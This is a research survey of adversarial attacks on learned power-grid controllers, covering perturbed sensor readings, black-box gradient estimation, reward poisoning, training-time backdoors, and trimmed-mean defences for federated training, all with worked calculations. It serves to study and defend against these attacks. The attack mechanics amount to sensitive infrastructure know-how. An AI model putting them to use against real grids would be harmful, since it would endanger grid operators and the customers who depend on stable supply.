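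An attacker may control only some of the inputs. In the two-reading example, the same ε moves the command by 0.06 through x alone and by 0.08 through y alone. Fawzi and colleagues found that an attacker restricted to a random 1 per cent of the possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long. Protecting most of the measurements therefore helps less than expected if the policy relies heavily on the exposed ones.

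### Finding the worst direction

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the worst small perturbation changes every input by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. In the example, changing both readings by 0.02 in this way moves the command by 0.02 × (3 + 4) = 0.14.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an image classifier, the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the method uses the gradient of this loss to alter the image. This takes one gradient calculation of the kind used in training. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

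Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Unlike a labelled test image, an agent's observation does not come with a correct action. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing learned policies, explains that the method therefore treats the action the policy prefers on the true observation as the correct one. The perturbation then pushes the policy away from that action.

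*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it tested were less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. This contradicts the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that the method works because neural networks behave almost linearly. The method can still work when the network is not close to linear, but J δ is then only a first estimate of the damage. Stronger methods take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

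A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient without knowing the network. The attacker tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower value of one reading, and uses the difference between the resulting commands to estimate the slope for that reading. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's outputs but not its formula. *ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack of this kind on image classifiers and reported performance comparable to the leading white-box method of the time.

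Such estimates take many queries for images, which have many pixels, but an agent with five inputs needs only about ten queries per estimate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) also covers methods for attackers who see only which category a network chose. An attacker learns more from a frequency controller, because its command is a number. Chen, Arnold and colleagues add that the estimate can be rough as long as the signs are right. Their attack took less than half a second per step on average, while data in a typical control centre updates every two to six seconds.

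The assumption that an attacker could query the controller is more doubtful. Chen, Arnold and colleagues consider it realistic, but a controller in service receives a stream of measurements and sends commands to real generators, so testing it with invented readings would disturb the grid and might alert the operator. An attacker with a copy of the controller would avoid this problem, though someone with a complete copy could calculate the gradient without querying it.

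### Why errors build up over time

An image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image. A controller's mistake changes the grid, and the next observation comes from that changed grid. Suppose that 95 per cent of any deviation remains from one step to the next and that a false reading adds a push of size c at every step. If all the pushes have the same direction, the deviation approaches

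c(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = c/(1 − 0.95) = 20c.

If the errors have random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical deviation is c/√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2c. Repeated steps therefore widen the gap between random and deliberate errors, much as additional inputs do. A controller with few inputs that looks fairly safe over one step can be considerably more exposed over a hundred.

The integral term makes the effect of a steady measurement error grow over time. Suppose the control centre's frequency reading is 0.1 Hz too high in an isolated area with β = 21 and an integral gain of 0.01 per second. The false reading adds 21 × 0.1/60 = 0.035 pu to the ACE. In the first second, the controller lowers the generators' setpoint by only 0.00035 pu. It keeps lowering the setpoint, through commands that would not look unusual individually, until the reading is 60 Hz. By then the total change is 0.035 pu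 and the true frequency is 59.9 Hz.

That calculation describes a conventional controller, but a learned one can have the same problem if it observes the integral of ACE. When Dini and colleagues added random errors to one area's frequency and tie-line readings, control deteriorated badly in that area and also worsened in the other two. The errors stopped at 60 seconds, but their effect lasted several seconds more. Dini and colleagues attribute this to the integral in the agent's observation.

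In a linear system, measurement errors unrelated to the state of the grid shift the frequency but don't make a stable loop unstable. An attacker who can watch the frequency is more dangerous, because errors that depend on the frequency change the loop's effective response. Mohamed and Kundur's attacking agent could watch the frequency. In detailed simulations of two microgrids, its false frequency readings pushed the rate of change of frequency past the relay limit of 3 Hz per second. In a third, the agent did the same by switching a load equal to 18 per cent of the microgrid's rating. The generator's control was conventional in all three, so feedback can turn false data into an outage even when the controller has no neural network.

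### Early tests on learned grid controllers

Chen, Arnold and colleagues compared random errors with deliberate ones of the same overall size. Their agents controlled voltage by adjusting generators and storage on a 6-bus network and on the IEEE 39-bus system. The reward was a negative score that penalised energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside the permitted range. On the larger system, an agent trained with the actor-critic method A2C scored −1.42 without an attack, −2.22 with random errors and −8.21 when the attacker chose errors to change the agent's commands as much as possible. The deliberate errors lowered its score by over eight times as much as the random ones.

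A second agent, trained with PPO, shows how noisy these scores are. It scored −2.91 without an attack and −1.72 with random errors, so the random errors seemed to help. Under deliberate errors, its average fell to −15.44, with a standard deviation of 12.5. Deliberate errors clearly lowered both agents' scores, but the exact ratios are not reliable.

In a separate task, an agent switched lines and rearranged connections to keep a network running as demand changed. Random errors lowered its average reward by about 17 per cent and deliberate ones by 79 per cent. The study also found that some commands were much less sensitive to attack than others. The active power of two generators in the 39-bus system hardly changed under attack, which suggests that an operator could identify in advance which of an agent's outputs most need protection.

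Wan and colleagues studied a faster task, in which an agent cuts off customers after a fault so that the voltage can recover. The agent observes the voltage at four points of the IEEE 39-bus system and the remaining load at three. Their results show that the action an attack steers the agent towards can matter more than the size of the measurement error. Ordinary gradient attacks pushed the agent away from its preferred action, and the voltage spent 0.9 per cent of the time below the required recovery curve, compared with 0.7 per cent without an attack. Other attacks changed the observations by the same average amount but pushed the agent towards cutting no load, and the voltage then spent between 27 and 39 per cent of the time below the curve.

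A smaller change in a command can therefore do more harm than a larger one. During a shortfall, a large error that makes the agent add generation may do little damage, while a smaller error in the other direction deepens the shortfall. The formula J δ measures how far an attacker can move the command, but the effect on the grid needs a separate calculation.

The targeted attacks of Wan and colleagues also worked against agents they were not designed for. When the researchers fed false data prepared on one agent to two others, trained with different methods, time below the recovery curve rose by about 27 percentage points for one and 15 for the other. Keeping a controller's parameters secret therefore gives only partial protection if an attacker can train a similar agent.

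Two proposed defences use the short history in the agent's input. One replaces the latest observation with the earlier one that differs from it most, and the other swaps the two. Under the targeted attacks, the first defence reduced the time below the curve to between 0.7 and 16 per cent, and the second reduced it to between 3 and 18 per cent. Without an attack, each defence lowered the agent's average reward by about 5 per cent.

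Both assume that the attacker changed the latest observation the most. Wan and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew this would have to accept a weaker attack, but their main experiments do not test such an attacker. The method would also have a particular drawback in frequency control, where acting on older data adds lag and so reduces how strongly the controller can respond without becoming unstable.

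### Attacks on learned load frequency control

Neither of these studies concerned frequency. *A Hybrid Monotonic Neural Network Approach* (2024) addresses fast gradient sign attacks on load frequency control across several areas. It combines adversarial reinforcement learning with a monotonic network, whose output can only rise or only fall as an input rises. Monotonicity can rule out a response with the wrong sign, but by itself it does not limit how sharply the output changes with the input.

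*Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the more cautious design, in which an agent adjusts the gains of a PID controller. The researchers assumed an attacker with limited capabilities and used zeroth-order optimisation, so the attack did not need the agent's parameters. They concluded that the adaptive controller is inherently vulnerable. To make it more robust, they used adversarial training, which exposes the agent to perturbed observations while it learns. The abstract gives no figures for the damage or the improvement, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how serious it is.

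A simplified version of this design shows where the weakness lies. Let the command be u = −K(e)e, where e is the measured frequency deviation and K(e) is the gain that the agent chooses after observing it. A small false change δ in the reading then changes the command by

Δu ≈ −Kδ − eK′δ,

where K′ is the rate at which the agent changes the gain as e changes. The term −Kδ is the same for a conventional controller with that gain. The term −eK′δ comes from the agent, and it vanishes when the measured deviation is zero. The learned part of the controller is therefore most exposed during a disturbance. With a deviation of −0.005 pu, or 0.3 Hz, a gain of 20 produces a command of 0.10 pu. If false data led the agent to raise the gain to 30, the command would be 0.15 pu.

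## Are learned controllers easier to mislead than conventional ones?

False measurements can mislead any controller that acts on them, and researchers disagree about whether learned controllers are easier to mislead. *Impact analysis of adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning* describes learning agents as inherently susceptible because they depend on real-time observations and feedback, but conventional controllers also depend on both. Shereen and colleagues found that learned agents were harder to mislead than the model-based controllers they tested. Existing comparisons do not settle the question for frequency control, mainly because the controllers being compared had different information.

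### The limit of a single sensor

Suppose that the only frequency sensor in an isolated area reads 0.05 Hz too high. An integral controller then settles the true frequency 0.05 Hz too low, at 59.95 Hz. A more sophisticated controller would do no better. Let y = Δf + b be the reading, where b is the sensor's error, and let the governors and turbines respond instantly. The swing equation becomes

M dy/dt = ΔPc − (D + 1/R)y − [ΔPL − (D + 1/R)b].

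The same equation describes an accurate sensor in an area whose load is smaller by (D + 1/R)b. With D + 1/R = 21, the difference is 21 × 0.05/60 = 0.0175 pu. Once the error is present, the two cases produce identical readings, so a controller issues the same commands in both, whether it is learned or conventional. A controller that correctly returns the frequency to 60 Hz after a load change of 0.0175 pu will therefore hold it at 59.95 Hz when the sensor is wrong.

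A controller needs other information to tell a false frequency reading from a true one. A second, independent sensor would provide it, and a record of recent readings might. Inertia prevents the true frequency from jumping, so a sudden error would stand out in the record, but an error that grew slowly would look like the effect of an ordinary change in demand.

Experiments on balancing a pole on a cart using a camera suggest the same conclusion. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), an unstable system and poor sensing limited both a reinforcement learning controller and one designed by conventional robust methods.

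Using several sensors can make the problem worse if each one feeds a separate integral controller. *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) analyses a grid in which every generator integrates its own frequency reading. Unless all the sensors have exactly the same error, the grid has no steady state. In a steady state all generators would share one frequency, and two sensors with different errors could not both read 60 Hz. One controller therefore keeps raising its generator's output while another keeps lowering it.

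Their remedy is a leaky integral controller, which gradually discards the error it has accumulated. Its command settles at a value proportional to the reading, which limits the effect of a false reading but means the controller no longer removes the whole deviation after a change in load. Suppose the leaky controller's steady response in the isolated area is as strong as the area's natural response of 21. The 0.05 Hz sensor error then shifts the true frequency by only 0.025 Hz, but after the earlier load step of 0.1 pu, the frequency stays 0.1/42 = 0.0024 pu, or 0.14 Hz, too low. Engineers can thus make a conventional controller harder to mislead by making it respond less to its measurements. Training could produce the same trade-off in a learned controller without anyone choosing it.

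### A conventional controller with frozen readings

In January 2019, a conventional load frequency controller in Germany acted on wrong data for 44 hours. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) traces the problem to a technical fault in a communication line, not an attack. The fault froze the readings from four tie lines to Austria at a total export of 723 MW. German wind generation then dropped from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the real flow reversed to an import of up to 330 MW. The controller calculated a surplus that did not exist and cut generation.

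Europe's frequency averaged 0.03 Hz below its planned 50 Hz during the fault. On the evening of 10 January, it dipped further, as it regularly does when power schedules change each hour, and reached 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation in Continental Europe since 2006. An automatic scheme in France cut about 1.7 GW of industrial load, which helped the frequency recover.

The German ACE had looked normal throughout because the controller was driving the false value to zero. The controller treated low frequency combined with high exports as a sign of a shortage elsewhere in Europe. Operators compared the two values the controller received for each line, but these agreed because both came from the same frozen reading.

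Data from the whole continent did contain a contradiction. The planned exchanges of all areas add up to zero, and so do the actual ones, so the tie-line terms cancel when all the ACEs are added:

sum of ACEs = (sum of β) × Δf.

When the frequency is low, this sum must be negative. The coordinators found that it was positive, so some area's data had to be wrong, but they could not tell from the sum which area it was. Engineers found the fault the next morning by comparing the controller's inputs with measurements taken elsewhere.

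ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes more independent checks that European operators have since added. They include separate communication paths, alarms for readings that stop changing, and a comparison between atomic clocks and a clock that counts the grid's cycles. The comparison triggers an alarm when the clocks differ by 6 seconds, and a frequency 0.03 Hz too low makes the grid clock lose about 8.6 seconds in four hours. None of these checks depends on whether the controller is conventional or learned.

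### Attacks on learned and model-based voltage control

Shereen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using simulations of a 380-volt microgrid with four inverter-connected generators. Each run lasted 1.2 seconds, with secondary control active after the first 0.2 seconds. The average load varied by up to 20 per cent between runs.

The study tested four voltage controllers. The first was a distributed model-based controller that uses measurements from neighbouring generators as well as its own. The second was a variant that discards neighbours' readings when they are unusually high or low. The microgrid had too few communication links for this variant to work as designed, so each generator in effect used only its own measurements. The other two were sets of learned agents, one trained with PPO and the other with A2C. Each agent received its own generator's voltage and frequency at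 the current and previous steps, and set that generator's voltage reference.

The attacker was also a learning agent, trained separately against each controller for 20,000 runs. It could change voltage readings by up to 0.1 per unit (pu), or 38 volts, and frequency readings by up to 0.01 pu, or 0.6 Hz. The table gives the maximum voltage deviation in pu, averaged over the four generators and 50 runs, when the attacker could alter all four generators' readings.

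| Controller under attack | Attack trained on model-based | Attack trained on model-based, own readings only | Attack trained on PPO | Attack trained on A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Model-based, own readings only | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| PPO | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| A2C | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.068 |

When each attack was tested on the controller it was trained against, the deviation was 0.166 pu under model-based control and 0.048 pu under PPO, a ratio of about 3.5. This overstates the difference, because the supposedly optimal attack on PPO was not optimal. The attack trained against the model-based controller caused a larger deviation under PPO, 0.066 pu. If each controller is judged by the most damaging attack tested on it, the ratio falls to about 2.6. Shereen and colleagues suggest that attacks on the learned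 agents are harder to train because the agents' output is more random. That would hinder an attacker using this method, but a better search might find more damaging attacks.

Even so, both sets of learned agents did better than both model-based controllers against every attack in the table. Access to neighbours' readings explains only part of this, since the model-based variant without that access still had at least twice the deviation of PPO.

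A more likely explanation is how the controllers use their readings. The model-based rules set the rate at which the voltage reference changes, so the effect of a steady false reading accumulates, as in frequency control. The learned agents set the reference directly. By the single-sensor argument, a controller that fully corrected a false voltage reading of 0.1 pu would move the true voltage by 0.1 pu. The PPO agents moved it by at most 0.066 pu, so they may have behaved more like a leaky controller. If so, they could be slower or less accurate after a large change in load, which the study did not test.

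The results of the random attacks support this interpretation. Random errors sometimes did more damage against the model-based controller than trained attacks did against the learned agents. However, the random errors were always positive, so they raised each measurement by half the permitted maximum on average, and this kind of steady bias accumulates.

In almost every case, an attacker who altered the readings of two of the microgrid's four generators did nearly as much harm as one who altered the readings of all four. This was true for both learned and model-based control.

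In all of these tests, the learned agents controlled only voltage, while a model-based controller handled frequency. The study is also of little use for judging DDPG, the method behind many learned frequency controllers, because the researchers could not train satisfactory voltage agents with it.

A later voltage study found learned control far more fragile. Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, simulated a 14-bus microgrid with six inverter-connected resources. Cooperating actor-critic agents controlled the voltage well under normal conditions, but the system became unstable when an attacker falsified measurements or altered the voltage references sent to the inverters. Cooperation may be part of the reason, because these agents depend on shared measurements and communication,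 whereas those of Shereen and colleagues used only local readings. The abstract mentions no conventional controller under the same attacks, so the result shows that learned control can fail badly but doesn't establish whether conventional control would have survived. The attack on the voltage references also acts after the agents have made their decisions, so it is a poor test of how easily false data misleads them.

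### What lets a controller recover from a false reading?

For frequency control, Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (2024), in *DRL2FC*, report a clear advantage for a learned controller. They compared it with three conventional ones on a simulated grid with two areas:

- a tuned PID controller
- a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), whose gains minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort
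- model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the grid to plan its next commands

All four controllers performed similarly after ordinary load changes. In the test the paper plots, the load in area 1 rose by 0.01 pu, and then a constant false offset of 0.01 pu was added to area 2's frequency reading. The conventional controllers left a lasting frequency deviation, while the learned one returned the frequency to its planned value.

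A short calculation shows why conventional control fails here. Let P be the excess power that area 1 exports to area 2, and let both areas have the same β. Integral control in each area drives the measured ACE to zero:

area 1: P + βΔf = 0

area 2: −P + β(Δf + b) = 0.

Adding the two equations gives Δf = −b/2. With b = 0.01 pu, the true frequency settles 0.005 pu too low, or 0.3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. Area 2's readings show a high frequency and excess imports, just as they would if area 1 had an uncorrected surplus. Those two readings alone would give a controller no basis for changing its command.

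Area 1's sensor provides the missing evidence, since both areas have the same frequency once the grid has settled. The two readings would differ by 0.01 pu, so one of them must be wrong. The difference does not show which one, but the agent trained in a simulation that included attacks. If those attacks usually affected area 2's sensor, the agent could have learned to give that sensor less weight. Dimitropoulos and colleagues do not make clear whether the agent received both areas' readings, or whether the attacks in the tests also appeared in training. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the result comes from a better way of using the data or from prior knowledge of the attack.

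The difference in information is plainer in *Cyberattack Aware Load Frequency Control in Power Systems*, by Fahim, Atat and colleagues, which uses a 486-bus model of the Iberian grid. It combines a learned controller with an attack detector and a demand forecast. When the detector raises an alarm, the controller uses the forecast in place of the measured demand. In the test, this controller kept the frequency much steadier than a PID controller that had neither the detector nor the forecast, but a PID controller with both might have done equally well. The learned controller in *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids* (2025) also relies on an observer, a program that uses a model to estimate the grid's true state and the false data. Such an observer could also correct the inputs of a conventional controller.

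### Differences between learned controllers

Learned controllers also differ widely. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studied demand response, in which customers shift their electricity use to help the grid. Its agents charged and discharged a battery in one simulated building, using 31 inputs such as weather, prices and the building's consumption. One agent, trained with PPO, chose among 20 fixed charging levels, while another, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), could choose any level in a continuous range.

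Without an attack, the PPO and SAC agents performed almost equally well. The PPO agent reduced the building's electricity consumption to 0.88 of what it would have been without a learned controller. Under the stronger of two gradient attacks, with the same perturbation bound for both agents, consumption rose to 0.96 of that baseline with PPO and 1.24 with SAC. The attack reversed the choice between charging and discharging in 26 per cent of steps for PPO and 96 per cent for SAC.

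To test whether the training method or the fixed levels made the difference, the researchers also trained a PPO agent with a continuous range. An attack designed to be hard to detect raised consumption by 0.025 for PPO with fixed levels, 0.104 for PPO with a continuous range and 0.085 for SAC, on the same scale. The fixed levels seem to matter more than the training method, probably because a small change in a reading often leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The test is not perfectly controlled, since the continuous PPO agent needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes.

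The ranking also depends on the measure. The same attack increased sudden changes in consumption slightly more for PPO with fixed levels than for SAC. Those sudden changes could matter more than total consumption to a grid operator concerned with frequency.

Many learned frequency controllers choose setpoints from a continuous range, as the SAC agent does. Restricting them to fixed levels might make them harder to mislead, but the frequency could not settle exactly at its planned value if the setpoint needed for balance lay between two levels. The battery study did not simulate grid frequency, so it cannot show whether the added robustness would justify the loss of precision.

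How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of commands. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested two learned controllers on the same simulated wind farm under a worst-case attack on their sensors. The farm still produced 7.9 per cent more power than the baseline with the controller trained alongside attacking agents, but 39 per cent less with the one trained on preset random errors.

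### What would make a comparison fair?

A fair test would first tune both controllers under the same conditions. If the learned agent trains in a simulation that includes attacks, engineers should choose the conventional controller's gains in the same simulation, and should be allowed to add a leak to its integral term. Both controllers should also restore the frequency about equally well after ordinary load changes. Otherwise, a controller could appear robust simply because it barely responds to its measurements.

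A fair comparison would give the learned and conventional controllers the same information, including past readings, measurements from other areas, forecasts and any attack detector. In the two-area example, a conventional controller could compare the two frequency readings and use a preset rule to decide which sensor to disregard. If the learned agent still did better with the same data and the same knowledge of likely attacks, its advantage would more plausibly come from learning.

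Researchers should optimise the attack separately for each controller, under the same limits on what the attacker can change. Shereen and colleagues trained five attackers against each controller, yet some attackers trained on other controllers did more damage to PPO than those trained on it, so repeating the same training is not enough. Researchers should try several search methods, test every attack on every controller and report the worst outcome for each. They should measure that outcome by the grid's largest frequency deviation, the rate of change of frequency and whether relays would trip, because a conventional controller has no training reward to compare with an agent's.

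## Can an attacker corrupt a controller while it learns?

If an attacker corrupts a controller's training, the policy will keep responding wrongly to accurate readings after the attacker leaves. Falsifying a controller's readings has an effect only while the attacker keeps doing it, because the policy itself still works normally when the readings are accurate. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) likewise distinguishes attacks in operation, which change an algorithm's decisions, from poisoning, which changes the policy that produces them.

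A faulty sensor illustrates the difference. Suppose that during training the sensor reads 0.05 Hz too high, and that the reward is minus the square of the frequency deviation. If the agent's observation and reward both come from this sensor, the agent learns to bring the reading to 60 Hz. This rule is correct and will hold the grid at 60 Hz once the sensor is repaired. If only the reward comes from the faulty sensor and the observation is accurate, the agent gets the highest reward when the true frequency is 59.95 Hz, so it learns to hold the grid there. It will keep doing so after training, when it no longer receives a reward and every reading is correct.

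To remove a fault introduced during training, the operator has to retrain the policy on clean data or restore an earlier copy. Both require knowing when the corruption began.

A controller that keeps learning on the grid is more exposed to attack than one trained only in simulation, because any false measurement it receives in operation also becomes training data. Dini and colleagues trained their MADDPG agents in simulation and then stopped the learning, so an attacker would have needed access to the simulator, the training code or the stored data to corrupt it.

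### Poisoned data and altered rewards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning attacks on machine learning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, for instance by sending false updates to a model that several parties train together. A reinforcement learning agent's training data include rewards, and an attacker may be able to corrupt the agent by changing only those.

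*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of records. The attacker chose a target policy and looked for the smallest changes to the recorded rewards that would make the agent learn it. Changing only the rewards worked against both a simple learner and a conventional linear quadratic regulator, so a controller fitted to data can be vulnerable even without a neural network.

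In actor-critic training, a false reward distorts the critic's value estimate for the command just before it. Because the critic's estimate for each step depends on its estimate for the next, later updates spread the error to earlier commands that led to the same situation. The actor then shifts towards whichever commands now appear best. MADDPG's critics learn from every area's data, so corrupted records from one area can alter the policies in every area.

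The damage depends on the size of the false rewards as well as their number. In the faulty-sensor example, suppose that the reward uses a reading that is too high by b in only a share p of the training steps, chosen at random. Holding a steady deviation x then earns an average reward of

−[(1 − p)x² + p(x + b)²],

which is highest at x = −pb. If 5 per cent of the steps have an error of 0.05 Hz, the learned frequency is only 0.0025 Hz too low. A shift of 0.05 Hz would need errors of 1 Hz, which a basic check on the training data should catch.

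An attacker can do more damage than random errors would by choosing which training steps to corrupt. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an attacker who knew neither the agent's learning algorithm nor how its environment worked. Their attacks corrupted the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, yet agents trained with several leading methods, including PPO and SAC, learned poor policies. The tests used standard control problems and tasks in a physics simulator, not power grids.

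### Backdoors

*SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, describes an attacker who interferes with training to plant a backdoor, so that the agent reliably takes a particular action when it observes a chosen trigger. Without the trigger, the agent can behave normally, so acceptance tests on ordinary load changes might not reveal the backdoor, though they might catch a poisoned policy that always performs badly.

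NIST notes that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the data the model receives in operation. The attacker uses the training data to plant the behaviour and the operational data to trigger it. An attacker who controls the training program's source code can also plant the behaviour there, particularly if a company outsources the training.

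An attacker has less room to hide a trigger in a frequency controller with five inputs than in an image with thousands of pixels. The trigger would have to be a pattern in readings such as frequency and tie-line power. Ordinary tests would probably reveal the backdoor if that pattern often occurred by chance, and a check on incoming data might reject the pattern if it never occurred on a healthy grid.

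Early backdoor research also assumed that attackers had unrealistic control over rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the leading methods allowed rewards and penalties of any size, and proves that these methods have limitations when rewards must stay within realistic bounds. The paper's own attack, which also manipulates the agent's actions during training, succeeded significantly more often within those bounds. Rejecting extreme rewards is therefore a useful precaution but not a complete defence.

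### What have researchers tested on grids?

Very few published studies test poisoning on load frequency control itself. The closest is *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), a simulation study presented at the Resilience Week conference. Its agent controls both voltage and frequency in a microgrid that runs on its own. The agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the action value Q of each available command and the agent normally picks the one with the highest estimate.

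The study compared false data injection, spoofing, backdoors, reward poisoning and combined attacks on the agent's observations and commands. It measured loss of reward, deviations in frequency and voltage, and a combined index of stability. Large sensor attacks left the agent unable to observe the grid, but operators could detect them more easily. Subtle attacks that depended on the grid's state or altered the reward also degraded control significantly, and conventional monitoring missed them. The combined attacks had severe effects and temporarily destabilised frequency and voltage.

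The abstract gives no figures, so it does not show how much worse one attack was than another. It also refers to the channels of the "trained" network, so the attacks may all have come after training. The timing matters most for reward poisoning, because a trained policy computes its commands from observations alone, and a false reward can change its score but not its behaviour. Lost reward was one of the study's measures, so an attack on the reward could look harmful even if the frequency did not change. The frequency and voltage deviations would be better evidence of damage to the policy, but only if the agent was still learning when the attack began.

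Taher and Sarwat also list reward feedback among the weak points of cooperative voltage agents, but they did not test an attack on it.

### One false site among several

Learning from several sites gives an attacker more places to interfere. Gunn, Jang and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* for an agent that set energy prices in microgrids. The agent learned from trajectories, which are records of what happened at each site over a run. The attacker altered the trajectories from a small fraction of the microgrid controllers to push the agent's learning in the wrong direction.

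The alterations slowed learning significantly, and larger ones made the agent operate at a loss. Customers who both produce and consume electricity paid more and used their batteries less, and peak demand rose. The proposed defence removes the trajectories with the greatest influence on the learning step. In frequency control, this could also discard unaltered records of rare, severe disturbances, which may be the most useful part of the data.

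Federated learning lets sites train a model together without pooling such records. A central server sends every site the current model. Each site trains it on local data and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes, applies them and starts the next round. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach partly because it suits microgrids with different owners who do not want to share data. That project moved its learned controls from simulation to a physical test bed. However, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* points out that federated reinforcement learning is open to poisoning because federated learning and reinforcement learning are each vulnerable to it.

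The server cannot inspect the data behind an update, and with plain averaging a single site that sends false updates can shift the result by any amount. A common remedy is the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it separately for each parameter. The server discards a share β of the highest values and the same share of the lowest, then averages the rest. "Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose.

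Suppose five sites are training a model together. For one parameter, the four honest sites send changes of 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13, which average 0.105. The server sets β to 20 per cent, so it drops the highest value and the lowest.

| Change sent by the false site | Plain average of all five | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | −0.316 | 0.097 |
| 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| 2.00 | 0.484 | 0.113 |

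When the false site sends −2.00, the plain average has the wrong sign, so the shared model moves away from what the honest sites learned. The trimmed mean drops −2.00 and 0.13 and averages the other three, which gives (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.11)/3 ≈ 0.097. No single false value can push the trimmed mean outside the range 0.097 to 0.113.

That range is narrow because the honest sites sent similar values. If they had sent −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.27, their average would still be 0.105, but one false site could move the trimmed mean to anywhere between 0.05 and 0.157. Microgrids with different generators, batteries and loads are likely to differ in this way. A small push in the same direction every round could also add up.

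Trimming fails if the server underestimates the number of false sites. If the site that sent 0.13 in the original example also became false, and both false sites sent −2.00, the server would remove only one of the two false values and the trimmed mean would be −0.61. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) requires β to be at least the share of false participants. To protect against two false sites out of five, the server must drop two values from each end, which leaves only the middle one.

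Even the best rule cannot remove the effect of false sites completely. If each of m sites has n data points and a share α of the sites is false, Yin and colleagues show that the error cannot in general fall below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

Adding sites shrinks the second term, but the first shrinks only if the share of false sites falls or each site has more data. The analysis assumes that all honest sites draw their data from the same distribution, which fits poorly when microgrids differ.

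Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier trimmed-mean methods for reinforcement learning guarantee only that the agents finish near the result they would have reached without an attack, and it is generally hard to determine how near. In their method, agents compare copies of messages that arrive by different routes. They proved that this can recover the attack-free result exactly if every agent is honest and the attacker can alter only a limited number of messages between them. The proof therefore does not cover a site that an attacker controls. They tested the method on groups of robots moving in formation.

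### A federated defence for microgrids

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) applies the trimmed mean to four connected microgrids. Each microgrid has an agent that can change the electrical properties of some power lines, charge or discharge batteries, adjust power exchange with neighbouring microgrids, or disconnect from them. These changes are meant to expose false measurements that an attacker prepared for the grid's earlier configuration. The agents do not control frequency, and the simulation calculates power flows without modelling how generators speed up or slow down.

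Each site shares the part of its neural network that interprets observations and keeps the part that chooses actions private. The server filters the shared updates with a trimmed mean and gives more weight to sites with higher rewards and better attack detection. However, each site reports its own reward and detection score, so a malicious site could exaggerate both.

Peivand and Nosratabadi state that training converges if fewer than a quarter of the sites are false. Their test system has four sites, so the guarantee does not cover even one false site. The filter might still work in that case, because it drops the highest and lowest of the four values for each parameter.

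In the poisoning test, the method reduced the error in the averaged update by 98.62 per cent compared with plain averaging. The paper does not state how many sites were false. The false updates were between about 22 and 131 times the size of a normal one, which makes them easy to filter out. Yin and colleagues note that moderate false values are harder to detect and can still do significant harm. The test does not show how the poisoned training would have affected the microgrids.

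It is unclear how much, if at all, the defence reduces performance when there is no attack. In a comparison that appears to involve no poisoned updates, the full method received 9.6 per cent less reward than plain averaging with 118-bus microgrids, and 0.6 per cent more with 30-bus microgrids. The trimmed mean without the extra weighting received 1.5 per cent more on the larger system and 1.6 per cent less on the smaller one. Peivand and Nosratabadi do not report how much these rewards vary between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

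Operators could avoid false updates from other sites by training each microgrid separately. On the larger system, federated training raised the share of attacked steps that the agents detected only slightly, from 54.6 to 55.3 per cent, while the false-alarm rate rose from 8.8 to 14.2 per cent. The energy cut off from customers also rose by two-thirds, because the microgrids disconnected from one another more often. Federated training helped more when a policy was used on a microgrid it had not been trained on. Detection then fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points without federated training.

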